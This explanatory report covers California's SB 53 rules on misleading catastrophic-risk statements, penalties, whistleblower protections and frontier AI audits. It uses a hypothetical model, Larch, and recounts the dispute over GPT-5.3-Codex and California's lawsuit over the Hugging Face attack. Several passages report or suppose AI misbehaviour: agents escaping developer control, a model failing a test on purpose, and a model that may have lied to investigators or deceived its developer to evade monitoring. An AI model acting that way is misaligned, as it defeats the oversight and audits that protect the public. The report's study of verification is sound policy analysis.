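California bars frontier developers of any size from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or followed their frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest belief does not protect a developer if the belief was careless.

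The ban applies to statements anywhere, including blog posts and interviews. But a false claim about how well Larch writes Spanish would not break it, because the claim does not concern catastrophic risk. The statute does not define "materially", so a court would probably ask whether the statement could have changed a reasonable reader's view of the risk.

Suppose Larch succeeded in three of its 40 attempts to break into the mock network, but the developer reports that it failed every time. The statement is false, and it is material because the developer had decided that two successes would put Larch above the threshold. The developer's defence would depend on how the mistake happened. If a software fault hid the successes and staff had checked the logs with normal care, the exception probably applies. If an engineer had reported the fault and her managers ignored her, they may still have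 believed the figure, but that belief would not have been reasonable.

If the developer instead ran ten batches and reported only the one with no successes, "Larch failed 40 times in a row" would be true but misleading. The developer could hardly claim good faith if it chose that batch for its result. It would have a better defence if it discarded the other nine because the mock network was broken.

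Real cases can be much harder to judge. Anthropic publicly claimed a research speed-up below a factor of 2, and a critic could call that misleading because one of its private indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below 2, which seems a strong defence.

Omissions are harder to punish, because the ban applies only to statements. If Larch's developer leaves out a required item, such as the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, it commits a different violation, failing to publish a compliant report. Leaving out the token limit could make a broad claim such as "Larch cannot break into a company network" misleading, but it matters less if the report claims only that Larch failed 40 attempts. If the developer never mentions that two engineers opposed the release, there may be no statement to challenge.

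If a framework is ambiguous, a court could find that a developer broke the law by violating it, even if the developer's statement that it followed the framework was lawful. Suppose Larch's developer promises in its framework to add extra monitoring for models with "advanced" hacking ability. It releases Larch without that monitoring, believing that "advanced" refers only to the highest of its three capability levels, and states that it followed the framework. The good-faith exception protects that statement if the developer's reading was honest and reasonable. But breaking the framework is a separate violation, which the exception does not cover.

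The act does not specify whose reading of a developer's framework prevails. The developer knows what it meant, but if courts accepted any meaning it offered later, the duty to follow the framework would barely constrain it. The act requires courts to interpret its own provisions liberally, in line with its purposes, which gives them some reason to prefer a reading of the framework that holds the developer to its promises.

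### Penalties and who can sue

A court can fine a large frontier developer for a misleading statement, a missing or inadequate document, a failure to report a critical safety incident, or a breach of its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to a developer with revenue of $300 million, but the act sets no fine if that developer breaks it.

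For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the maximum EU fine would be at least 15 times as high. The total penalty could be larger if a developer commits several violations, but the act does not explain how to count them. If a company repeats one false sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the attorney general and the company could disagree about whether it committed three violations or one.

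### Employees who report violations

The attorney general has to learn about a violation before suing over it. If a report lists Larch's 40 failures but leaves out nine batches, readers cannot detect the omission, but the engineers who ran those batches can.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

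Suppose an engineer reports the missing batches and loses her job. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. The person who raises a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the concerns and responses at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. This may lead the company to correct a misleading draft before publication, whereas a fine would come too late to help readers.

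These protections do not cover an engineer who gives the missing results to a journalist. A salesperson who overhears a discussion of those results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still applies. SB 53's special rules do not protect Fernhill's testers, because they do not work for the developer.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI was publicly accused of breaking it. The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework.

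OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the first release that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. A model at this level removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient evidence for a High rating. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so it applied the High safeguards against cyber misuse as a precaution.

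The accusation was about a different set of safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that when cyber risk is high, OpenAI's framework also requires protections against the model itself, meant to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before releasing the model.

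OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card that it reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

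Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not think the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The Midas Project also thought OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in its two decisions. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but it did not apply the other safeguards because the model had not shown one. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as hacking, it might have needed both sets of safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

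OpenAI's claim that it followed the law may qualify for the good-faith exception. It explained its reading in the system card, which makes it harder to argue that it was hiding something. Whether it followed its framework depends on what the framework required at the time of release. A system card can clarify an earlier promise but should not be able to weaken it. If OpenAI had made a material change to its framework, it would have had to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

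The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, and it is unclear whether one followed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened a formal investigation into a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack. He announced it in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and does not mention SB 53 or a transparency report.

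California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

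SB 53 prohibits similar misconduct, but the complaint's caption instead cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state does not have to show that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk. Bonta can also ask the court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits, while SB 53 allows only fines.

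He is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, the fines for 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, even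 an official with subpoena power can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer.

SB 53's reporting rules may also fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. In September, Governor Newsom asked experts whether the definition should include incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

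Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They claim that the danger forced them to divert resources from other work. Private groups that think a transparency report misled them may therefore be able to sue under this law, but it is unclear whether a court would let them use it to enforce duties that SB 53 leaves to the attorney general.

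### Annual audits in Illinois

An audit can uncover problems before an accident happens or a whistleblower comes forward. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor each year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its obligations, but does not have to test the model.

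To check Larch's report, an auditor would need to compare it with the developer's framework, test logs, contracts and records of decisions.

| Claim in Larch's report | What an audit could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larch failed all 40 attempts | A success in the logs, or batches the report left out | A tool that would have helped Larch succeed |
| Fernhill tested Larch for ten days | Access records that show only six days | Whether ten days were enough |
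| Larch is below our threshold | A threshold that staff raised after seeing the results | A threshold that was too high from the start |
| We followed our framework | A required biological assessment that nobody did | A danger that the framework does not cover |

An auditor could confirm every claim in the report even if Larch were dangerous. For example, Larch might have recognised the mock network as a test and failed on purpose. The developer would still have accurately reported the 40 failures in the logs.

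Timing also limits what an annual audit can do. If the developer releases Larch in February and the auditor finishes in December, customers will have used the model for ten months before anyone learns of an error in its report. The main benefit may come earlier, because staff who expect an auditor to check the logs have a reason to keep them and to write the report more carefully.

### Four levels of assurance

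An audit can establish more when the auditor has to take less on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe audits of increasing strength.

AAL-1, the level of today's best audits, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. An auditor of Larch might read the logs of the 40 attempts and interview the staff who ran them, but would have to take the developer's word that no other logs existed. AAL-2 is a more demanding review. At AAL-3, which is not yet achievable, the auditor would depend less on the developer's word. AAL-4 is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor, for example by hiding a second set of logs.

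If an audit report stated its level, readers would be less likely to give it too much weight. At AAL-1, "we found no unreported tests of Larch" would mean that the auditor found none in the records it saw. It would take an AAL-4 audit for the same sentence to be strong evidence that there were none.

### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws govern who can carry out an audit but don't require developers to have one.

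Under AB 1405, anyone who offers an audit of the controls needed to comply with state law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not check its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. It must keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

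An auditor who checked whether Larch's developer followed SB 53 would probably have to register. Fernhill probably would not have to, because it tested whether Larch could hack and did not examine legal compliance. If so, the independence rules would not apply to most of the outside testing described in system cards.

SB 813 creates a voluntary category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. An audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm caused by AI, which gives developers a reason to pay for one. It also gives them a reason to look for an auditor likely to approve their work, so the rules on auditor independence matter.

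California may tighten these rules. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws sooner, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year. An expert quoted by CIO Dive expects the registration system to be a first step towards more required audits.

### The White House Accord and voluntary pledges

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September 2026. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

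The word "or" leaves companies considerable choice. One could ask an auditor to check whether it followed its framework, another could hire a firm to review a single safety procedure, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could add more to a transparency report than the accord does, because an embedded evaluator can compare the report with private evidence. METR found differences between the two when it reviewed Anthropic's estimates. But the companies can negotiate the terms of a voluntary review, and unlike Illinois's law, the pledges do not give the public a right to an audit report.

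A voluntary promise may still have some legal force. If a developer falsely claimed in its report that an embedded evaluator had checked its assessment of catastrophic risk, it could break California's ban on misleading statements, even though no law required it to invite the evaluator.

### Proposals for stronger verification

Newsom's September order also asked experts for advice on several proposals, including having transparency reports independently checked and placing independent verification organisations inside frontier companies to carry out regular audits and evaluations (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

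The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further than Illinois's audits. They call for the state to set baseline safety standards and for companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testing could show that a model is dangerous even if its developer had fully followed a weak framework.

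Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The panel recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might help Fernhill's testers. These recommendations are not law, and legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December.

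To make evaluators less dependent on developers, the panel suggests that California consider having state officials assign them instead of letting developers choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. If a state official chose Fernhill, the firm would have less reason to fear losing Larch's next test over an unfavourable report.

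The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, focuses more on making the existing law work. Under its approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The report calls on California to strengthen its system of evaluations and assessments and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends deciding how officials should sort incident reports to find the urgent ones.

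Carnegie expects more legislation to follow SB 53 and thinks that evidence gathered under it can improve later rules. But evidence from companies will be a weak basis for new rules if nobody can check it, so verification must begin before the evidence is complete.

The Carnegie report also shows how closely connected people in this field are. It discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, that another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and that a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

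### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

The companies that would have to pay for an audit seem able to afford it. Even a $5 million audit, far more expensive than Fernhill's $300,000 test, would take only 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more. The Newsom panel would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund public computing. This would make audits more expensive and could discourage companies from buying them where they are voluntary.

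A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem, especially if strict independence rules exclude many of them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with developers can create conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Starting audits in 2028 gives the auditing profession time to grow. Auditors can also divide the work. An accountant may be able to check whether a company kept all its test logs, while an AI specialist judges whether a missing result matters. Having the state assign auditors would make them more independent but would not increase their number.

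AI could help auditors read large numbers of records, but they may not be able to trust its answers. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used an OpenAI model to help examine what OpenAI's agents had done. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them, because a version of it had taken part in the attack (TNW, 2026).

Audits can also be reduced to checking for formal compliance. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, while one that had promised demanding tests might fail for missing a single step. That would give developers another reason to promise little. Baseline standards set by the state would reduce this problem because developers could not avoid them by weakening their own frameworks.

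The science may not yet support detailed standards for testing models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. If officials require the same test for every model, the results could therefore be tidy but reveal little about real use.

This objection applies more strongly to prescribing particular tests than to checking a developer's records. An auditor does not need a settled science of evaluation to find out how many times Larch attacked the mock network. The auditor could choose one claim from the transparency report at random, trace it to the original logs, and ask the staff who ran the test whether anything is missing.
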